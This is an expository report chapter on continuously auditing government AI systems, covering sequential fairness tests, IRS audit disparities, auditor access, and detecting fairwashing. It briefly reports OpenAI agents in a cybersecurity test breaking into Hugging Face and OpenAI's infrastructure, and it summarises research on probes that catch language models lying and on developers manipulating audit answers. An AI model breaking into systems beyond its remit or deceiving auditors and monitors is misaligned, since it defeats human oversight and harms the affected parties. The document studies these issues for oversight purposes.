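The idea comes from financial auditing. In the late 1980s, AT&T Bell Laboratories developed a "continuous process auditing system" to help internal auditors check large, paperless computer systems running in real time. Vasarhelyi and Halper's *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems*, first published in 1991, describes how the tool drew key figures from those systems and displayed them on auditors' workstations. At first it would use reports that the systems already produced. Later it would monitor the systems directly, which was more intrusive but let auditors check much more.

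A continuous audit of an AI system depends on statistics as well as records, because fairness requirements usually concern rates across many people, so no single decision violates them. Financial auditors, by contrast, can often judge a transaction on its own, for example by matching a payment to an invoice.

### From a logged decision to a correction

The audit repeats the same six steps for as long as the system runs:

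1. The agency logs each case, with its inputs, score, model version and date, and what the official decided.
2. Software calculates the chosen measures, such as the share of each group that the model flags.
3. It compares them with thresholds that the agency set before launch.
4. If a measure crosses its threshold, a named person receives an alarm.
5. That person looks for the cause. Running old cases through the current model shows whether the model has changed. If it has not, the applicants or the officials' decisions may have.
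6. The agency suspends the system, corrects it, or records why the result is justified.

The other steps are impossible without the first. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, uses a commercial search platform to match job seekers with vacancies. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The agency had not recorded which search terms its analysts used, which candidates the platform left out, or what usually happened after it sent employers a shortlist. The platform let analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody could tell how often they did.

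A single audit can quickly go out of date. In the remaining records, the gap between men's and women's chances of reaching a shortlist fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented change to the model. The overall shortlisting rate roughly halved over the same period, from about 18 to 9 per cent. That alone might have halved the gap, but it doesn't explain the rest of the fall. Galdón-Clavell, whose firm sells audits, argues for continuous evaluation alongside periodic audits.

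Published results from continuous audits in government are scarce. In *AI auditing AI* (Route Fifty, 2025), Alan Shark proposes using AI systems to monitor other AI systems in real time. He writes that governments are beginning to experiment with algorithmic auditing, but names no examples. An AI auditor could read thousands of refusal letters, which simple statistical monitoring cannot do. But as Shark acknowledges, it could share the blind spots of the system it checks if both learned from similar data.

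### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

An ordinary statistical test at the 5 per cent level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing is wrong. If an agency runs a separate test on each month's new cases, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. Over five years it is 95 per cent. Staff who have investigated several false alarms have good reason to ignore the next alarm.

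The agency could make each test stricter. Dividing the 5 per cent by 12 covers one year, but leaves nothing for the next. To continue indefinitely, the agency could allow 2.5 per cent in the first month and halve that figure every month afterwards. By the twelfth month, the test would raise an alarm only for a result that chance produces about once in 82,000 tries, and it would miss most real problems.

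Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tried both approaches in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), using data on credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. Repeated tests without a correction raised far too many false alarms. Tests with the halving correction generally detected unfairness more slowly than the researchers' own method, which treats the audit as a series of bets.

### Betting that the system is unfair

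The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the system flags group A more often than group B. Cases arrive in pairs, one from each group. Before seeing a pair, the auditor chooses λ, the fraction of wealth to stake. D is 1 if the system flags only the person from group A, −1 if it flags only the person from group B, and 0 if it flags both or neither. After each pair,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λD)

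Suppose λ is 0.2 and the system flags only A in the first pair, both in the second, only B in the third and only A in the fourth. The auditor's wealth goes from 1 to 1.2, stays there, falls to 0.96 and rises to 1.152. The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm, so the threshold is 20 if α is 5 per cent.

If the system flags both groups at the same rate, D averages zero and the auditor's expected wealth stays at 1. An auditor who stops on reaching 20 still can't expect to finish with more than 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent over the whole life of the audit, however often the auditor looks at the results. This is Ville's inequality.

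If the system is unfair, wealth tends to grow. Suppose the system flags 40 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, and λ is 0.2.

| Result of a pair | Probability | Wealth multiplied by | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A flagged | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| Only B flagged | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.8 | −0.223 |
| Both or neither | 0.54 | 1 | 0 |

Logarithms turn the repeated multiplication into addition. The logarithm of wealth grows by an average of 0.28 × 0.182 − 0.18 × 0.223, or about 0.0109, per pair. The logarithm of 20 is 2.996, so the alarm takes about 2.996 / 0.0109 = 275 pairs on average. The exact average is slightly higher because wealth usually jumps past 20. Individual audits vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 200 pairs.

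An auditor who bets too much can lose wealth even when the system is treating the groups differently. With λ at 0.5, the average logarithm in this example is negative, so the auditor's wealth would typically shrink. The auditor doesn't know the gap in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start λ at zero and adjust it after each pair, using only earlier results. λ can become negative, which means betting that group B is flagged more often. Finding a good value this way takes some extra pairs.

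Small gaps take much longer to detect. If the rates were 35 and 30 per cent, the alarm would need about 1,050 pairs even with the best fixed λ. Amsterdam's pilot handled nearly 1,600 applications, which make at most 800 pairs, so a monitor there would probably have caught a gap of 10 points but could easily have missed one of 5 points.

An agency may also tolerate a small gap, ε. The auditor then replaces D with D − ε, plays a second game in the opposite direction, and raises the alarm if either game reaches 2/α, which is 40 here. With a tolerance of 5 points, the 10-point gap in the example would take about 1,340 pairs to detect.

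### What the guarantee assumes

The 5 per cent guarantee holds only if the auditor sets λ before seeing each pair, knows which group each person belongs to, and receives cases drawn at random from each group. An agency that chose which cases to send could make an unfair system look fair. Sampling some people more often than others is acceptable if the auditor knows each person's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

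The absence of an alarm means only that the evidence is still too weak to trigger one. Chugg and colleagues also warn that a poorly designed audit may certify a system as fair while hiding problems that are harder to check. Barcelona Activa's records included no candidates aged 55 or over, although that group made up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. A monitor comparing the people in those records would not have detected this omission.

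Monitoring many offices brings back the problem of repeated tests. With 100 offices, the simplest remedy is to raise the alarm level from 20 to 2,000. In the 40-and-30 per cent example, detecting one unfair office would then take about 700 pairs instead of 275. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) develops methods for monitoring many data streams at once. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses the betting approach to detect changes in how a language model behaves.

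### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives or in how well it handles them. The US tax agency, the IRS, encountered it within a single filing season. Many people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers, file early, and they are very different from those who file late. The IRS had been selecting a fixed number of cases from this changing mix of returns, according to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024). It has since switched to adjusting its selection as the mix changes.

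If the flag rates for both groups drift upward together, the betting test's 5 per cent guarantee still holds. The test will eventually detect a gap between the groups if it persists, but may miss one that opens and then closes.

A long fair period can delay the alarm, because the auditor loses money betting against a fair system. With λ fixed at 0.2 and both flag rates at 35 per cent, the auditor's wealth would typically fall to about 0.01 after 500 pairs. If the rates then became 40 and 30 per cent, the auditor would need about 700 more pairs to raise the alarm. Chugg and colleagues' method reduces this delay by moving λ towards zero while the system looks fair.

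A cumulative-sum monitor adds up how far each period's gap exceeds an allowed level and resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative, so a long run of good years does not delay a later alarm. Small excesses can add up to an alarm even if none would trigger one alone. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) offers an open-source monitor of this kind and contrasts it with Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which judges each period separately. However, a standard cumulative-sum monitor will eventually raise a false alarm even if the system stays fair.

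No monitor can guarantee that a system will be fair in the future. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) shows that, without assumptions about how the environment changes, fairness is easy to check over a finite run of outcomes but not over an infinite one.

### Late answers and missing answers

An agency knows immediately whom its model flagged, but it may not learn for months or years whether the flag was right. Most tax audits finish within six years of filing. The measured rate of wrongful flags would therefore often apply to an older version of the model. Cases that close quickly may also differ from those that close slowly, for instance because contested findings take longer to resolve. An agency can monitor flag rates for early warning and add error rates as cases close.

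Some outcomes are never known because agencies usually learn the truth only about the people they investigate, a problem called selective labels. Retraining a model on records from those investigations can make its blind spots permanent.

To estimate how much fraud the model misses, the agency can investigate some people at random, including some the model did not flag. Suppose a model leaves 100,000 people unflagged, and the agency checks 1,000 of them at random and finds 10 cases of fraud. It can then estimate that the model missed about 1,000 cases, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 500 to 1,800. But 990 people who did nothing wrong were also investigated, so the agency should keep these checks as light as it can.

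The agency need not check everyone with equal probability. It could check high-risk people often and give each low-risk person a 1 in 50 chance, then count each low-risk case it checks 50 times in its estimates. If some people have no chance of being checked, the agency can't use weighting to find out what it is missing among them.

### Racial disparity in US tax examinations

For years, IRS staff have checked randomly selected tax returns almost line by line to estimate how much tax people fail to report. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used nearly 72,000 of these examinations, together with records of about 148 million returns and 780,000 ordinary examinations for the 2014 tax year.

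The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They calculated the gap in examination rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. In the first, a person with a 70 per cent probability of being Black counted as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This mixes the two groups and so understates the gap. In the second, they fitted a straight line to show how the examination rate rose with the probability of being Black. This overstates the gap, because names and neighbourhoods are also linked to other things that affect examination, such as income.

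North Carolina voter records, in which people had stated their race, supported the view that the two estimates erred in opposite directions. The true gap was therefore probably between them, at 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. The IRS examined only about 0.5 per cent of all returns, and Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be examined as other taxpayers.

Most of the gap came from EITC claimants, whom the IRS selected largely by automated rules and risk scores that did not use race. The random examinations let the researchers test possible causes of the gap by simulating different ways of choosing 1.45 per cent of claimants, the share that the IRS examined.

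| Returns chosen for examination | Black claimants examined | Non-Black claimants examined |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS's main selection programme looked for wrongly claimed credits, often involving children who did not qualify. Black claimants made such errors more often, and the researchers suggest this was partly because the rules fit some family arrangements poorly. The largest underpayments came mostly from unreported business income, and disproportionately from non-Black taxpayers. Ordinary examinations aimed at credits would have revealed much less of this.

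Errors in prediction probably added to the gap, along with the choice of target. Selecting audits with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits would have produced a smaller gap than the IRS's actual selections did. A likely source of error is that birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack information about the father.

Changing the target would not produce equal rates either, since non-Black claimants would then face more examinations. It would also cost more, because examining an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The researchers estimated that the extra underpayments found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS might have to examine fewer claimants until it had more trained staff.

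GAO found another weakness in the records from ordinary examinations. If a taxpayer doesn't reply, or sends too little evidence, the IRS closes the case as a "change", which counts towards its measure of success. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. A monitor using these results could wrongly count an unanswered letter as a correct prediction.

### Who has to act on the alarm?

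The tax study was a one-off investigation that depended on unusual access. On his first day in office in 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to assess racial equity in their programmes. According to Stanford HAI (2023), the university's AI institute, that order led the Treasury to work with Stanford researchers on the data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee (IRS, 2023), IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote that internal work had confirmed the general findings. He said the agency would substantially reduce examinations focused on the EITC and similar credits. It had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. It was also piloting two other ways to select cases, and Werfel promised to publish the results.

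A year later, the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's subcommittee called the changes promising but could not thoroughly assess whether they would work from the data available. In August 2025, more than two years after the study first appeared, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported that the IRS had developed and tested two new selection models but had no results yet from its efforts. TIGTA (2025) also found that the IRS had set no goals for measuring success, and recommended that it define measures and start monitoring the disparity.

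Conducting fewer examinations reduces the number of people who face one unfairly, but it doesn't correct how they are selected. If the IRS halved its EITC examinations and chose them as before, the rates in the table would fall to 1.50 and 0.52 per cent, and Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely to face one. Hood (2026), in *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reports that examinations still fall overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, but we can't tell from this whether the racial gap has changed.

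The IRS also has fewer people to investigate an alarm. Its workforce shrank by 25 per cent during the period covered by TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). The agency opened over 120,000 fewer examinations in 2025 than in 2024, according to Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. Random examinations use the same staff as examinations expected to bring in money, so a short-staffed agency may be tempted to cut the random ones first.

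Current rules leave much of the response to the agency, which in the United States sets its own minimum level of performance. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, but as Galdón-Clavell points out, much of the necessary data belongs to the agency using the system. Article 26 will require that agency to suspend a system and inform the provider and the regulator if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency will be the first to judge whether a statistical alarm gives it such a reason.

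Before launch, an agency could name who receives Alarms, set a deadline for investigating them, and arrange for the system to be suspended automatically unless a senior official gives written reasons to continue. Automatic suspension would give the agency a motive to choose lenient alarm thresholds, so someone outside the agency should approve them. Sending each alarm to an inspector general at the same time would make it harder for the agency to ignore. Suspending a system that pays benefits could harm people, so the safer default may be to have officials handle the cases during the investigation.

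## How much must an auditor be allowed to see?

An inspector general who is warned about an AI system still has to examine it, and the agency or its supplier often decides how closely they can do so.

### What outputs can reveal

Black-box testing, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs, answers some questions quickly. Suppose an auditor submits the same application twice, changing only the surname, and the two scores differ. If the system always gives the same score to the same input, that one pair shows that the system uses the surname.

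Showing that a fault is rare takes many more tests. As with a language model's refusals, if an auditor runs 3,000 random tests and finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1,000 failures in a million decisions, at 95 per cent confidence. A single failure in those tests would raise that upper limit to about 1,600 in a million. To lower the limit to 10 in a million, the auditor would need 300,000 tests without a failure.

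Comparing two groups also takes a lot of cases. If p₁ and p₂ are the groups' error rates, the number of cases the auditor needs from each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap. The auditor needs about 3,800 cases per group to distinguish an error rate of 10 per cent from one of 12 per cent, and about 14,700 to distinguish 10 per cent from 11. Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot handled fewer than 1,600 applications in total. The auditor must also know the right decision in every case, which the system's outputs don't show.

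Random tests easily miss a fault that affects only a few people. Suppose a benefits model wrongly refuses every applicant whose file combines records from two old databases, and 1 in 10,000 applicants has such a file. There is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 random tests would include none of these applicants. An auditor who suspected the fault could find it by testing one such applicant, but would first need a reason to suspect it.

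Deliberately planted faults are even harder to find. If a particular five-word phrase triggers the fault, and each word could be any of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ phrases to try.

### The argument over access

This problem is one reason Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more than black-box access. Nobody can try every input, so testers rely on their own ideas about which inputs matter. They also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot declines a harmful request, for example, a tester may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer, and the operator could later switch the filter off. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw in place.

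White-box access lets auditors compute how a small change in each part of an input would change the output, then use the result to search for inputs that make the system fail. They can also retrain a copy of the model to find harmful abilities that it doesn't normally show. With "outside-the-box" access to training data and documents, they can trace a bias to the records that caused it.

Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least black-box access, which is compatible with the view that such access is not enough. But many official US auditors have not used even black-box access, relying instead on documents and interviews.

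Companies have an interest in limiting how much they must let auditors see. While lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

How much an auditor gains from seeing inside also depends on the type of model. The formula for a logistic regression like Allegheny County's can be rearranged as

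log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

An auditor who can choose the inputs freely and see the exact probability can work out 20 weights and the constant b₀ from 21 well-chosen queries. Black-box access is then enough to recover the whole model. If the system shows only a score from 1 to 20, as Allegheny County's does, the auditor needs more queries and can only approximate the weights. No such simple calculation works for a deep neural network.

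### Access, data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much different resources help an auditor. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how many parameters it had, which they used as a measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

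| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

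At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's prediction or the text of its reply. The next level added the raw score behind the prediction, or the probabilities of the words in the reply. Further levels added the model's hidden layers, which lie between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output.

On the fairness task, a larger probe reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 2 to 10 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access to the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. For this kind of question, an auditor would do better to ask an agency for more queries than for access to its model's hidden layers.

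Access mattered more for detecting manipulation. In this test, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a similar input that produced the opposite prediction. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing.

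This brings the average to about 0.69, so even with every layer visible, the average probe would pick the wrong answer as the suspicious one in about three pairs out of ten. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely helped.

The simulated developer also took care to choose substitute inputs on which the model was about as confident as on the real ones. When the developer instead used the nearest input with the opposite prediction, the raw score alone was enough to detect the manipulation almost perfectly.

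In the lie-detection task, the language models labeled simple statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe had access to the question and the reply, but not the instructions. Its scores, on the same scale, rose by 0.13 on average when it also had access to the hidden layer nearest the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

More data could not fully replace that first layer. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, but 0.92 with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, it was 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. The benefit of access also depended on the model. Seeing every layer rather than only the text added 0.21 for Mistral's model but 0.08 for Google's Gemma.

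The probes did much worse on kinds of lie missing from their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind of lie, a model gave a different answer to a hazardous question because the user had stated a harmful purpose. On these lies, the probes scored 0.49 and 0.47 for two of the models, no better than guessing. More training data made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse on average, possibly because the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. An auditor in government is unlikely to have labelled examples of every kind of lie a model might tell, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how well the probes would work in an audit.

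The fairness and manipulation results also warrant caution because the classifiers had only five inputs and learned from artificial data. The probes had trained on more than 1,000 other classifiers for which the researchers already knew the right answers, whereas an agency's auditor usually has only one model. On the fairness task, that training is why the probes could get useful results from so few queries. An auditor who simply compared 50 people from each group could have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

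The experiment also tested only part of what white-box access allows. The probes had access to hidden layers, but not to the model's weights or training data, and they could not retrain the model. The small benefit of access on the fairness task therefore doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, whose argument relies largely on methods the experiment didn't test.

Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules on auditing specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. Auditors and companies could also then negotiate, since a company that won't reveal a model's internals might agree to provide more queries. On the manipulation task, however, no number of queries made up for seeing only the prediction.

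### When agencies withhold records

Access can also fail for reasons unrelated to technology. In January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order and instructed agency heads to give it full and prompt access to all unclassified records and IT systems. Members of Congress asked GAO to check whether agencies had protected the data. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports what six agencies provided during the 18-month audit.

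| Agency | Information on which systems DOGE staff could use | Information on security controls |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Partial | Limited |
| Department of Education | Partial | Limited |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Partial | Limited |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial | None |
| Small Business Administration (SBA) | None | None |
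| Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) | None | None |

The first four agencies reported that DOGE staff had access to more than 23 systems containing personal information. GAO could not determine whether those staff could view that information or change it. The security records also had gaps that should have been easy to fill. For example, the Department of Education provided security rules signed by five of its six DOGE team members but did not respond to GAO's repeated requests for the sixth member's signed copy.

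*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports the agencies' reasons for resisting the audit. The CFPB, the SEC and the Department of Education cited pending litigation or the nature of the information. The CFPB also complained of an "undue burden on its operations". NOAA's general counsel disputed that GAO could legally conduct an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, its most senior member from the minority party. GAO replied that it had ample authority, had routinely obtained such information for earlier audits, and was held to the same confidentiality requirements as the head of the agency.

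Because records were missing, GAO concluded that Congress and the public lack assurance that the agencies had the necessary controls. The missing records do not show that anyone misused data. When GAO got records, it reached firmer conclusions, some of them favourable. At the National Labor Relations Board, it checked sign-in logs and found no evidence that DOGE staff had accessed the systems between mid-April and late July 2025. At the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, it found that the bureau had implemented 5 of 14 selected security controls.

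GAO also asked 25 agencies for records on DOGE personnel, such as ethics training records, and 10 provided them too late or not at all, the news outlet MeriTalk reported.

This was an audit of data security, but an auditor of an AI system needs similar records, such as logs of who changed a threshold and when. Agencies withheld sign-in logs and training certificates from an auditor with a statutory right to see them, even though these records are not opaque in the way a neural network is. The VA had filled in every compliance field for its deployed high-impact AI, so full answers in a public inventory do not guarantee that an agency will answer an auditor.

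### Auditors at the suppliers

Governments also rely on models from private companies, which can often decide whether outside investigators get access and on what terms. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three researchers, two from the nonprofit evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation. They note that the break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's AI safety law, which defines reportable incidents narrowly.

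Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms:

- The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits.
- They investigated seven agreed questions, within dates that OpenAI set. The agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure was out of scope, as were the company's investigation and planned fixes.
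- OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It also limited the report to 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model writes out intermediate steps. The private version had more than 100.
- The researchers took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the main model involved in the break-in.

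The investigation still produced a detailed account. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI invited them back twice, once to clarify how it had built the datasets and once to provide a more complete set of transcripts. The researchers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says so. But they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Goyal and colleagues' measure of computing power leaves out the work of analyzing the material, since it counts only the size of the probe.

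Wijk and colleagues acknowledged another problem with depending on an invitation. They knew their report might discourage companies from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents in future, and this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and refusing payment removed one conflict of interest. But an investigator who hopes to be invited again still has a reason to be gentle with the company.

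METR has since said that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run all the models involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff, The Decoder reported.

One alternative is an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on embedded evaluation. Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. A government could use both and have the outside auditors repeat the embedded evaluators' tests that only require querying the model.

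The White House has also obtained promises from six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, the companies are to form internal safety teams and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, by which time the companies also aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

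These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start without criteria, because the standards are due a month after the hiring deadline. Since the standards are internal, a company could pass by setting lenient ones. An audit of the supplier would also leave out much of what matters in government, such as whether a benefits office gives the model the right records or whether staff check its answers.

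### The case for secrecy

Companies and agencies have some good reasons to limit access, including privacy. A fraud model is trained on real people's records, and Goyal and colleagues cite research in which ordinary queries extracted training data from language models. Amsterdam protected applicants' records by running journalists' tests itself and returning only totals.

Suppliers also have trade secrets and security to protect. Queries alone can help a competitor train a cheaper copy of a model or help an attacker find ways around its safeguards. Handing over the weights is riskier, because a company cannot take them back once they leak.

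Agencies also worry that people will adapt their behaviour if they know what a fraud model looks for. How serious this is depends on the criteria, since a claimant can easily change the wording of an application but not their age. The Dutch student finance agency's criteria had been public since 2012, yet in 2014 officials who used its risk scores found misuse about ten times as often as random checks did. Some students may not have known the criteria, so this is only weak evidence that publishing them is safe.

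These are better reasons for limiting what auditors may publish or take away than for limiting what they may see. Auditors can accept a duty of confidentiality, as GAO does, or work in a secure room. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. Auditors may need less access for some questions, since one hidden layer gave Goyal and colleagues' probes most of the benefit in detecting familiar kinds of lie. But if the analysis runs on the company's own computers, the auditor still needs a way to check that it was run on the model actually in use.

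## Is the system that was audited the one in use?

An auditor who tests a model on a supplier's computers, or through an interface set up for the audit, may not be testing the model that decides people's cases. The two may differ for innocent reasons, such as retraining. DWP's assessment of its advances model, for example, describes a version that the department planned to retrain. An agency can also keep the same model but change its settings, such as the threshold for flagging a case, or give it different data. Amsterdam changed the data when it moved Smart Check from old applications to new ones. In audit manipulation, an agency or supplier deliberately gives the auditor answers that differ from those the system gives in real use.

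### One source of answers

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that testing through a single interface cannot rule out manipulation. In the paper, the auditor sees only the system's answers to queries and passes the system if it treats two groups similarly enough. The threshold comes from a US hiring guideline, which requires the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate to be at least 80 per cent of the other group's. If the manipulated answers meet this threshold, the auditor cannot detect the manipulation.

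Suppose one agency has a fair system and passes on its real answers, while another has an unfair system but hands over answers that a fair one could have given. The auditor receives the same answers from both, so any rule that condemns the dishonest agency also condemns the honest one. Asking 100,000 questions instead of 1,000 doesn't help, because the two sets of answers can still be the same. In simulations by Goyal and colleagues, probes that had only a model's predictions did no better than chance, which is consistent with this result.

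The auditor therefore needs evidence that the audited body did not prepare. The revised text of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' paper mentions two cases in which outsiders had such evidence. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and what its users saw. Others found similar inconsistencies in Meta's advertising system. Nobody could have found these discrepancies using the official interface alone, though they don't prove deception, because an interface can be faulty.

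### Comparing the audit with real decisions

For a government system, the decision letters that people have already received could serve as a second source, since the agency cannot change a letter after sending it. The auditor enters the facts of each case into the system provided for the audit and checks whether its answer matches the letter.

Some answers will disagree even if the agency is honest, because a letter may leave out a relevant fact or an official may have overruled the model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues allow for this. Their auditor first estimates how often an honest body's answers would disagree with the second source, then looks for more mismatches than that would explain. The threshold, I₀, is the smallest number n for which

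Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ C(N, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)^(N − i) ≥ 1 − α

N is the number of cases compared, q is the chance of a mismatch in each case if the agency is honest, and α is the highest acceptable chance of a false accusation. C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N. The sum is the probability that an honest agency produces at most n mismatches.

Suppose the auditor compares 127 cases, q is 5.8 per cent and α is 5 per cent. An honest agency would produce about 7 mismatches on average. Under the paper's protocol, the auditor would accuse the agency at I₀ = 12 mismatches, but an honest agency would reach 12 in 6.6 per cent of audits, which is more than α. If the auditor requires 13 mismatches instead, the chance of a false accusation falls to about 3 per cent.

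If the agency has altered a share m of the answers, the chance of a mismatch in each case rises to

m × (1 − q) + (1 − m) × q

If 10 per cent of answers are altered, this figure is 14.6 per cent, and the auditor would detect the manipulation in about 94 per cent of audits. If only 5 per cent are altered, the auditor would detect it in about 54 per cent.

These results depend on a close match between the two sources. If officials often overrule the model and q is 20 per cent, I₀ rises to 33, and the auditor would detect a 10 per cent alteration less than half the time. Where case files record the model's score, the auditor should compare scores rather than final decisions.

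Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method in a simulation, using a model that predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. The model predicted this for women at only 24 per cent of the rate for men. The second source didn't record gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names, with 94.2 per cent accuracy. With a budget of 750 queries, the auditor detected the manipulation 70 per cent of the time by cross-checking 127 cases, and every time by cross-checking about 340. Detection rates ranged from 37 to 80 per cent across four kinds of manipulation. Because cross-checks use up queries, an auditor with a limited budget can do more of them only by measuring the gap between men and women less precisely.

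In a second experiment, which used the data behind the COMPAS reoffending tool, the auditor detected manipulation almost every time. The simulated model was so biased that a large share of its answers had to change for it to appear fair. The most biased systems may therefore be the easiest to catch this way.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the audited body can influence the estimate of q, the test can no longer reliably detect manipulation. They recommend estimating q from outside sources, such as a census. They also argue that regulators should have access to the interface the public uses, and should treat unfairness and deception as separate findings that need different legal responses.

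### Fingerprints and tamper-evident logs

An auditor can also compare the model files instead of the models' answers, using a cryptographic hash, which is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single weight in a model's file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the hash of the file the auditor tested matches the hash of the file on the agency's server, the files are identical. Computing a hash takes very little computation, but the auditor has to trust whoever computes it on the server.

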